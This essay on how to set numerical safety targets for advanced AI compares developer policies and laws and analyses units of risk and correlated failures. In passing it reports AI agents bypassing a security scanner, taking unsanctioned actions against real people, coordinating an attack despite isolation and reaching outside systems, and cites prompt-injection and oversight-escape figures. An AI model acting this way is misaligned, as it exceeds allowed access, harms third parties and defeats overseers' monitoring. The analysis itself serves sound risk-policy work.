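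All three policies cover deliberate misuse, unlike the aviation limit and the American military's definition of a mishap. They also cover harm that an AI system causes through its own actions. This makes them broader than most engineering targets. But attackers adapt to safeguards, so past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones.

### The European code and American laws

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter says a developer must set criteria for deciding whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable, and may proceed only if they are. Systemic risks include attacks with biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI.

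Under the code, the developer must define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and may add estimates of the risk itself, in words or in numbers. It must also leave a safety margin and justify its choices. But the code does not set the acceptable level of risk, so two companies could sign it and accept very different probabilities of the same catastrophe.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out certain crimes or cyber attacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law does not limit the probability of a catastrophe.

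The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across smaller incidents. If a model contributed to 100 separate attacks that each killed 40 people, none of them would meet the definition, even though 4,000 people would have died in total. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought that law closer to California's.

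Developers now keep separate documents for these laws. OpenAI published one in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code, but said its own framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic handles California's definition outside its main policy. A company can therefore use one definition of catastrophe for its own decisions and another to comply with the law.

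The table compares the texts with the six parts of a complete safety target.

| Part of the target | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Existential threats or global destabilisation | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm | Systemic risks | Over 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
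| Limit on probability | None | None | None | None | None |
| Basis | Users, teams or the industry; no period | Each deployment; no period | Each model and its deployment; no period | Each model; no fixed period | Each incident; no period |
| Causes | Misuse, theft, sabotage by AI, automated research | Misuse, misaligned AI, self-improvement | Misuse, misaligned AI, automated research | Misuse, manipulation, loss of control | Weapons, unsupervised crimes and cyber attacks, loss of control |
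| Standing | Company plans and industry recommendations | Voluntary condition for deployment | Voluntary condition for deployment | Condition for developers that sign | Duty to publish and follow a framework |
| Confidence | "Strong argument" | Advisers are "confident" | Partly subjective judgement | Safety margin | None stated |

### What "very low" covers

Anthropic also publishes a system card, or technical report, with each major model. The cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026, describe risks with ratings such as "very low" and "low". To compare such a rating with a limit from another industry, a reader would need to know the probability it stands for and the period and deployments it covers.

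A system card mainly covers one model, while Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, cover all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. When Anthropic introduced the reports, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). Its policy requires each report to include an overall assessment of risk, but the assessment does not have to give a probability, so a rating in words would be enough. The policy also does not specify the period the assessment should cover.

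The table shows the risk of catastrophe over ten years if "very low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance, a developer releases five models a year, and every assessment gives that rating. The last column assumes ten such developers and independent risks.

| "Very low" means 1 in 1,000 per… | One developer, ten years | Ten developers, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| developer, over the whole ten years | 0.1% | 1% |
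| six-month report on all its models | 2% | 18% |
| model, over its time in service | 4.9% | 39% |
| month, for all its models | 11% | 70% |

The rating and its probability are the same in every row, but the chance of catastrophe for one developer differs between rows by a factor of more than 100. It is also unclear what the developer means by "very low", which another reader might take to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

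Words can work as limits if somebody defines them, as the FAA did with "extremely improbable". An AI developer could similarly publish a range of probabilities and a period for each of its ratings. Even a wide range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year", would be much more informative than "very low".

Developers also describe their uncertainty about capabilities in words rather than numbers. OpenAI said it could not "rule out" critical abilities in Astra, which would have been true whether it thought the chance was 5 per cent or 60 per cent. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model had not reached a threshold for automated AI research. But it said that such thresholds were becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone,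 it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, the kind of structured argument that the UN rules require for automated cars. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its protections together are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". During training, these protections include cutting the model off from the internet and having teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out.

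Such tests can find weaknesses that a calculation would miss. But "sufficient" could mean a 1 in 100 chance of escape or a 1 in a million chance, and the acceptable figure would depend on how many training runs OpenAI does. The layers of protection may also fail together, since a model that is good at finding security flaws might defeat more than one.

### Marginal risk

The companies' policies also take into account what other developers do by considering marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline, such as the risk from tools already available. If anyone can download a model that gives instructions for an attack, a second company prevents few attacks by refusing to give the same instructions.

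How much risk a model is judged to add depends on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons use fixed baselines, which are the tools available in 2021 for OpenAI and a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for Anthropic. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the models that are public at the time, so its baseline moves as other companies release more capable models.

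With a moving baseline, small increases in risk can add up without limit. Suppose each new model may raise the expected number of catastrophic attacks per year by up to 10 per cent over the level just before its release. After two models, the number could be 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the original. If the rule instead compared the total risk with the level before the first model, all the models together could raise it by only 10 per cent.

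| Models released | Attacks per year, moving baseline | Attacks per year, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 25 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 50 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 9,100 |

After 97 models, the moving baseline would permit more than one expected attack per year, even though every developer had kept to the limit. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible developer could move the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

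A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Forum points out that it could hold back a careful developer while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If there were more terrorists, for example, total risk could exceed the limit even if no company released anything.

Ziosi and colleagues note that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, their own earlier models and their competitors' models. They compare the method with a principle in European transport under which a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. That principle works better for trains than for AI, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model may add to the risk from older models, especially if people have already downloaded them.

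OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must judge that this would not "meaningfully increase" overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the competitor's stop 90 per cent. If OpenAI lowered its figure to 91 per cent, its safeguards would still be stronger, but nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. The change would be harmless only if nearly all the users making those extra requests could have got the same help from the competitor.

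Anthropic gives a similar reason for changing its own policy. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is plausible if the others would continue, but every developer can argue this about its competitors, and each has a commercial reason to believe it.

Anthropic's policy partly protects against this. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must analyse absolute risk, meaning all the risk that remains after safeguards, and acknowledge when it is significant, even if Anthropic adds little to the industry's total. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for total risk to rise unnoticed, but they set no level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop if its competitors do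 not.

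## What to count as the unit for an AI system

To replace "very low" with a number, a developer would first have to choose a unit for it. An aircraft or a warhead is a single object that stays in service for decades. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, some for seconds and others for weeks. Many copies now work as agents, which carry out a task by themselves through a long series of actions, such as running programs and opening web pages. Each attempt at a task is called a run.

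The table compares seven possible units. Misuse is harm people cause on purpose with an AI system, and an accident is harm from a mistake. Loss of control means a system pursues something its operators don't want and they cannot readily stop it.

| Unit | What it measures well | What it misses | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer or action | How often a model misbehaves in ordinary use | Harm that builds up over many steps | Accidents, and misuse that needs only one answer |
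| One agent run | Whether a whole task ends in harm | Length of runs, and contact between them | Accidents |
| One running copy | How many agents could go wrong at once | Flaws that all copies share | Loss of control |
| One model | Abilities and flaws that all copies share | Amount of use, and later models | Misuse |
| One training run | Danger before release | Everything after release | Loss of control |
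| One developer-year | Everything one company does | The number of companies | All three |
| All advanced AI, per year | The total risk to the public | Who has to reduce it | All three |

### One answer or action

Single answers are the easiest unit to count. OpenAI describes one method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply, has a new model write another, and counts how many of the new replies are bad. When OpenAI compared its forecasts with the rates after release, the median error was a factor of 1.5, though some errors were far larger. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most other tests are little help in estimating frequency, because their prompts are unrepresentative and models can usually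 recognise them as tests.

OpenAI's method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that frequency would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI models process billions of queries a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a test of one million conversations.

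An average rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across questions. Suppose two models each give a dangerous answer to one question in a million on average. The first has the same one-in-a-million chance of doing so on every question, while the second always does so on one question in a million and never on the others. If a million people each ask a random question, either model will give one dangerous answer on average. But an attacker who finds a question the second model always fails on can get the dangerous answer every time.

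Jones and colleagues therefore estimate a separate probability, p, for each query. The chance that n queries produce at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p. To forecast the probability for the worst query in a large deployment, the researchers rank the queries in a small test by p, fit a line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale, and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed. However, their simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not adapt to the model's replies.

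Actions are a poor unit for long-running agents. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the risk per run is about 1 per cent, but this leaves out harm that arises only from several actions together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model got round the scanner in several steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI has since added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the run.

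### People who try again

An attacker can repeat a request until a safeguard fails. If a safeguard fails on average once in 10,000 attempts, the expected number of failures in 10,000 attempts is one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent, rising to 95 per cent with 30,000 attempts.

Real attempts are not fully independent, as tests of prompt injection show. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to read and follow. The table uses figures from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for Opus 5 and 4.8, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6. The last column shows what the results would be if attempts were independent. The tests differ, so only the first two rows can be compared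 with each other.

| Anthropic model | Success in one attempt | Success in several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

The likely reason is that some attacks work easily and others hardly ever do, however often the attacker repeats them. In the extreme case, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means that one request in 10,000 always succeeds and the rest never do. Repeating one randomly chosen request 10,000 times gives the attacker only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, instead of the 63 per cent chance if each attempt were independent. But attackers can vary their requests and learn from each refusal, and once somebody publishes a method that works, everyone can use it.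 Against such attackers, even the calculation for independent attempts may underestimate the risk.

A target for misuse could therefore limit the chance that an attacker succeeds with a stated amount of effort. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent over 10,000 independent attempts would require safeguards that fail in only about one attempt in a million. Blocking an account after ten attempts would also help, although an attacker who opened 1,000 accounts could still make 10,000 attempts.

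Companies do not report prompt injection results on the same basis. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 by number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. Results also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the same attack often succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen.

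### From one run to a yearly total

For accidents, a run is a better unit than an action because it usually ends in a result that somebody can judge. But a run can last a minute or a week, so a limit per run has the same weakness as a limit per flight. A developer could also halve its risk per run, without making anyone safer, by splitting every task between two runs.

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a rate per run for some serious misbehaviour. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs (8.2 per cent), an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Rates calculated from AISI's counts differ greatly between models.

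| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Expected in 1,000 similar runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 209 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 29 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 82 |

The 44 clean runs are weak evidence of a low rate, because by the rule of three they are compatible with a rate of up to 68 in 1,000. The 10 runs were also not independent, since some later agents reused accounts left behind by an earlier one. AISI counted 19 separate actions, but most came from a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

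The rate does not apply to ordinary deployment. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, given the agents open access to the internet, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with the right instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such actions are elsewhere.

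Even a far lower rate could produce a substantial total. Suppose ordinary conditions made unsanctioned actions a million times rarer, or about 1 in 12 million runs, and one developer's customers started a million runs a day. The yearly total is

365,000,000 runs × 1/12,200,000 = 30 runs with unsanctioned actions

If one in 1,000 of these led to a catastrophe, the developer could expect 0.03 catastrophes a year, or one every 33 years. Ten such developers would together have a 26 per cent chance of causing at least one in any given year. All these inputs except AISI's rate are invented, but anyone who states a target per run needs similar figures to work out how much risk it allows.

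The number of runs is also hard to forecast. EUROCONTROL's highest assumption for air traffic growth was 4.7 per cent a year, because airlines need time to buy aircraft and train pilots. An AI developer can start more copies as soon as it has the computers. If use grew by 20 per cent a week, it would be nine times as high after twelve weeks. The developer in the example would then go from one expected catastrophe every 33 years to one every four, but its risk per run would be unchanged, so it could still meet a limit set per run.

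### Copies of one model

Counting running copies shows how many agents could go wrong at the same moment. Treating them as independent units is misleading, though, because every copy has the same weights and therefore the same flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when several institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated, and applies this idea to forecasting. For language models, the correlation is less than perfect because they choose words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently.

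The Hugging Face attack shows how closely copies can follow one another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway and about 700 took part in the attack. If each of the 1,200 had an independent 1 in 100 chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. Of 533 agents that were in contact with the others before the attack, over 90 per cent joined, which is close to the all-or-nothing failure in the beta-factor model.

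About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one research model. Many had the same reason to misbehave, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Other agents then picked up the behaviour through communication. The incident counts as 700 failures if the unit is a copy, but one if the unit is a developer. Because copies can fail from a shared cause, 1,000 clean runs of one model in similar conditions are weaker evidence of safety than 1,000 clean independent trials.

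A copy is also poorly suited to inspecting other copies. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents. METR warned that Sol made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining, and might have missed deliberate deception. Sol's work was also hard to check by hand, and METR expected that some errors remained, so its figures for the attack are best read as estimates.

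Using models from different companies improves reliability less than it would if the models failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance, and a majority vote among five improved reliability by less than half as much as expected. Models from different companies also choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

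The problem may grow as models improve. In a study of AI agents in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Adding agents does not remove shared errors. If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of N agents is

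σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

When ρ is 0.2, ten agents reduce the variance to 28 per cent of its original value, but even a million agents cannot reduce it below 20 per cent. No one yet knows whether real markets or other uses of AI show the same pattern.

Some of the measured correlation depends on how researchers define independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will agree more often than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, the same effect Littlewood and Strigini described for separately written programs. The cause of the correlation makes little difference to a safety target, because a second model still catches fewer of the first one's mistakes than it would if they failed independently.

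### Models that developers soon replace

The model is the natural unit for abilities and flaws that all its copies share, which is why capability thresholds apply to models. It also works for misuse, since a model that can help one person make a weapon can help anyone with access to it. It works less well for the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people use the model.

Models also don't stay in service long enough to build up a safety record. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, released over about eight months. If a model serves for four months without a catastrophe, we can conclude from the rule of three, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it would cause fewer than nine a year. Some evidence carries over to the next model, and old conversations are useful for testing the new one, but users may ask a more capable model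 to do different things. Under a limit per model, each release also comes with a new allowance of risk, as each new type of aircraft does under the aviation limit.

### Training and internal use

An AI model can cause harm during training, whereas an aircraft cannot crash until it has been built. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, the model may already be running programs and using networks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test.

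The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not meant for release, so a target that covered only released models would leave out almost all of its copies. OpenAI's long-running model also misbehaved during internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. The policies that METR compared typically call for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic risk assessment to models released externally and only "in some cases internally".

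A limit per training run would cover the period before release, and it suits loss of control because a developer can decide on containment before the run begins. It would not cover misuse by customers. The developer also has to define which runs count. Suppose a company conducts 500 training runs a year, five of them large, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each. If all 500 count, the limit permits 0.05 expected catastrophes a year from training. If only the large ones count, it permits 0.0005, but the other 495 runs have no limit.

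### One developer, or all of them

A developer-year includes everything a company does in a year, from training and internal use to every model its customers run. It covers all three kinds of harm and makes one organisation responsible for them. A developer's limit stays the same if it releases more models or runs more copies, but the total risk allowed grows with the number of developers. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per developer-year permits 1 in 1,000 a year from ten developers and 1 in 100 from a hundred. It is also unclear which developer's limit an attack should count against if the attacker used one developer's model to plan it and another's to write the software.

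Released weights are harder to fit into a yearly limit. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas the FAA could ground the 737 MAX. Users can remove the model's safeguards and make as many attempts as they like in private, so a test with the filters off may be a better guide to the risk. If such a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and people use it for twenty years, the total added risk is about 1 in 500. As with satellites, a regulator would have to decide whether to count this risk in the year of release or spread it over the years of use. Counting it at release makes more sense, because the developer cannot prevent it afterwards.

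A released model's flaws can also spread through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that weaknesses in the larger model can spread to every model distilled from it. The paper proposes measuring a whole pool of models by the smallest number of different attacks needed to defeat a chosen share of them. If one attack defeats 95 models out of 100, the pool is fragile even if each model did well in separate tests.

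Counting all advanced AI together is the only way to include attackers who switch between models, flaws that several companies share, and models that no longer have an active developer. It also comes closest to measuring the risk the public faces. But nobody can test all advanced AI before release, and no single company can keep the total risk below a limit. A regulator would have to estimate the total from incomplete reports and divide the permitted risk among developers, including some outside its jurisdiction.

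## How goals for advanced AI should be stated

Few of the researchers who want numerical limits on the risk from AI have proposed a number. Most of the proposed limits are per year, but one is per attempt to keep a new AI system under control.

### The existing proposals

Koessler and colleagues would start with a risk threshold and use it to set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map the ways a model could cause harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold without extra safeguards. They don't propose a figure for AI, but they give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. They suggest counting harm over twelve months to match the business year, but point out that this would miss a weapon that takes several years to develop. Because estimates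 of AI risk are unreliable, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

In SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define "risk tolerance" as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity per unit of time. One example is a 10 per cent limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Another, which they call fictional, is a 1 per cent limit on the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage.

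The tolerance and the model's abilities together determine how good the safeguards must be. If the tolerance is 1 in a million per year and a model without safeguards would create a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the safeguards must remove 99.9 per cent of the risk. If the next model would create a risk of 1 in 100, they must remove 99.99 per cent, and the developer has to stop work until the safeguards can do that.

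It is less clear whether the tolerance applies to each developer or to all of them together. Campos and colleagues define it as a total for society but also describe it as a budget that developers may use. If ten developers each independently ran the full 10 per cent annual risk of an attack on critical infrastructure, the chance of at least one attack would be 65 per cent a year.

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reasoning that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, presumably also per year. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. The same article reports that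 the heads of Google and Anthropic put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10 and 25 per cent, without giving a time period. Ten per cent spread over a century is about 1 in 1,000 per year, but over a decade it is about 1 in 100 per year.

Russell's starting point is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's figure for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Tightening the NRC's figure by the same factor of 10 to 100 would have given 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. But extinction is far more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown. His figure is therefore a judgement about how rare extinction should be, and the comparison with nuclear power does little to support it.

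Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants companies to calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system that surpasses human intelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Compton's threshold for the first atomic test. The paper gives that threshold as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure Pearl Buck reported.

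The paper tries out a method of calculation on games in which a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one. If the stronger model leads by 400 rating points, enough for a chess player to win about ten games in eleven, the weaker model would prevent about 9 per cent of simulated escapes. As the judge of a debate, it would pick the right side 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The games are much simpler than supervising a real system, so these results are not estimates of the real danger. Tegmark himself puts the chance that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity at 90 per cent, according to PC Gamer.

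The Compton constant applies to one instance of a weaker system supervising a stronger one. If p is the constant and a new instance begins after every interval τ, the chance of still having control after time t is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 1 in 1,000 and there is a new instance every month, the chance of having lost control reaches 50 per cent after 58 years. With a new instance every week, that takes 13 years. A company that announced a Compton constant of 1 in 1,000 would therefore have to say how often it planned to take the risk.

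Other researchers want thresholds for a wider range of harms. Ziosi and colleagues cite work by Raman and colleagues at Berkeley on thresholds for toxicity, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm. Such harms can build up over millions of conversations without a single disaster, so a limit on them would have to be a rate, such as cases per year. Ziosi and colleagues note that others see serious difficulties in expressing these harms in the terms of risk management.

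### The argument for a limit on the total

The case for setting the primary goal on all advanced AI together has five steps:

1. What society has reason to limit is the chance of a catastrophe from all advanced AI over a given period.
2. A limit per model or per action lets that chance keep growing as people use more AI.
3. The primary goal should therefore cover the total.
4. Regulators can divide the total among developers, who can divide their shares among models.
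5. Each developer can estimate its share well enough to guide its decisions.

The second step holds for AI models as it does for reactors and satellites. A regulator could tighten the limit per model as the number of models grew, but it would need a limit on the total risk from all models to know how much to tighten it.

A limit on the total also makes it easier to decide which disasters count. Koessler and colleagues suggest borrowing a test from law, under which a harm counts only if it would not have happened without the model. If an attacker could have used any of ten similar models, the attack would have happened without any particular one, so no model would count as a cause. The attack would still count toward the total, because it would not have happened without any advanced AI.

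### Delay and forgone benefits

A strict limit on the total could delay AI that saves lives. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and meeting a stricter limit would delay it by one year. A 1 in 8,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people also amounts to a million expected deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Halving a 1 per cent chance would prevent 40 million expected deaths and easily justify the delay, but halving a chance of 2 in a million would prevent only 8,000, too few to justify it.

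Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example is a good reply to people who are merely impatient for AI, but the passenger loses only five minutes by refusing. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack, the family would have to weigh the risk of death from the jump against the risk of death from the delay.

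The harm from delay is mainly a reason to choose a looser number, and that number can still cover all advanced AI. Choosing the number is difficult because nobody has a good measure of AI's benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators decided how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

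Benefits can also be a reason to let the total permitted risk grow. If people use twice as much AI and gain twice as much from it, a fixed total halves the risk permitted per unit of benefit. Limits per unit of energy avoid this problem for nuclear power, and a similar limit would be reasonable for AI accidents that society can recover from. It is much less reasonable for extinction, which would end the benefits too. Jones's models also suggest that each gain in wealth justifies less risk than the one before. The case for a fixed total is therefore strongest for the largest catastrophes.

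AI might also prevent some catastrophes, for example by helping scientists develop a vaccine during a pandemic. Subtracting prevented catastrophes from the total would let a developer offset a real danger with a speculative benefit. Governments can instead consider these benefits when they set the target.

### Competition, newcomers and overlapping risks

Companies might not accept their shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but that none can do so alone because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. This is a strong objection to asking each company to limit itself, and a reason for a limit that binds all of them at once.

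However, no government can bind every developer in the world. If the goal is a total risk of 1 in a million per year and foreign developers alone create a risk of 5 in a million, domestic developers could not meet the goal even by closing down. The government could still hold domestic developers to the shares they would have had if everyone had complied, and negotiate with other countries over the excess. Letting domestic developers create as much risk as foreign ones would make the total worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that when companies take competitors' future models into account, each may behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

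New developers are easier to deal with, because a regulator can reserve part of the total for them, as it could for new chemical plants. If the reserve ran out, the regulator would have to shrink the existing shares or turn new developers away.

The developers' risks are harder to add up because each possible catastrophe has to be assigned to a developer. Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance per year of an attack that any one of ten developers' models could assist. The ten risks add up to 10 in a million if each developer counts every attack its model could assist, but to zero if each counts only the attacks that no other model could assist. Correlation between the developers' failures does not cause this difficulty, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however strong the correlation.

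A regulator could avoid both errors by dividing the risk according to each model's share of use. The shares would add up to the right total, but this would be an accounting rule rather than a measurement of what each developer caused, and companies would argue over it.

Some catastrophes might also require systems from more than one developer. Agents from two companies could together do something that neither company's agents would do alone, and no test of a single model would reveal it. The regulator has to reserve part of the total for such cases and estimate them itself.

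### Whether a developer can estimate its share

Nobody can show by testing that an AI system causes a catastrophe less than once in a million years, so a precise figure may give false confidence. But as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, a company that states no risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders find an unstated tolerance hard to examine.

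A rough estimate can also be enough to show that a risk is too high. Suppose a developer's share of the total is 1 in 20 million per year, and its estimated risk is 1 in 10,000 but could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. Even the lowest value in that range, 1 in a million, is 20 times the share, so the developer has clearly exceeded it. If the estimate were 1 in 20 million with the same uncertainty, the true risk could be as high as 1 in 200,000, and nobody could tell whether the developer complied. For now, estimates are much better at showing that a developer has exceeded its share than at showing that it has stayed within it.

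Developers would also have a reason to produce low estimates. An assessor who halves each of five probabilities that are multiplied together lowers the result by a factor of 32, and each change might look defensible. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate the steps. For a biological attack, one might estimate the chance that the attackers acquire the ingredients and another the chance that they release the weapon. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

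A more fundamental doubt is whether developers know what to estimate. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writing in their own names, examined five companies' safety frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or how the company would estimate it. The frameworks listed foreseeable dangers without estimating total risk, which includes dangers that nobody has foreseen. Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, made no commitments on highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues respond that poor understanding does not justify leaving out a danger, but that a case for its probability being below a stated figure would.

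The companies have since revised their policies, but the main policies still give no figure. Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish its estimate of total risk, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and how much remaining risk it will accept. They recognise that critics would dispute the numbers, and they say that prompting this dispute is largely the point. They also expect that honest figures would be alarmingly high, because they think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligent AI with today's understanding. Someone who thinks the risk is low has just as much reason to want the figures published.

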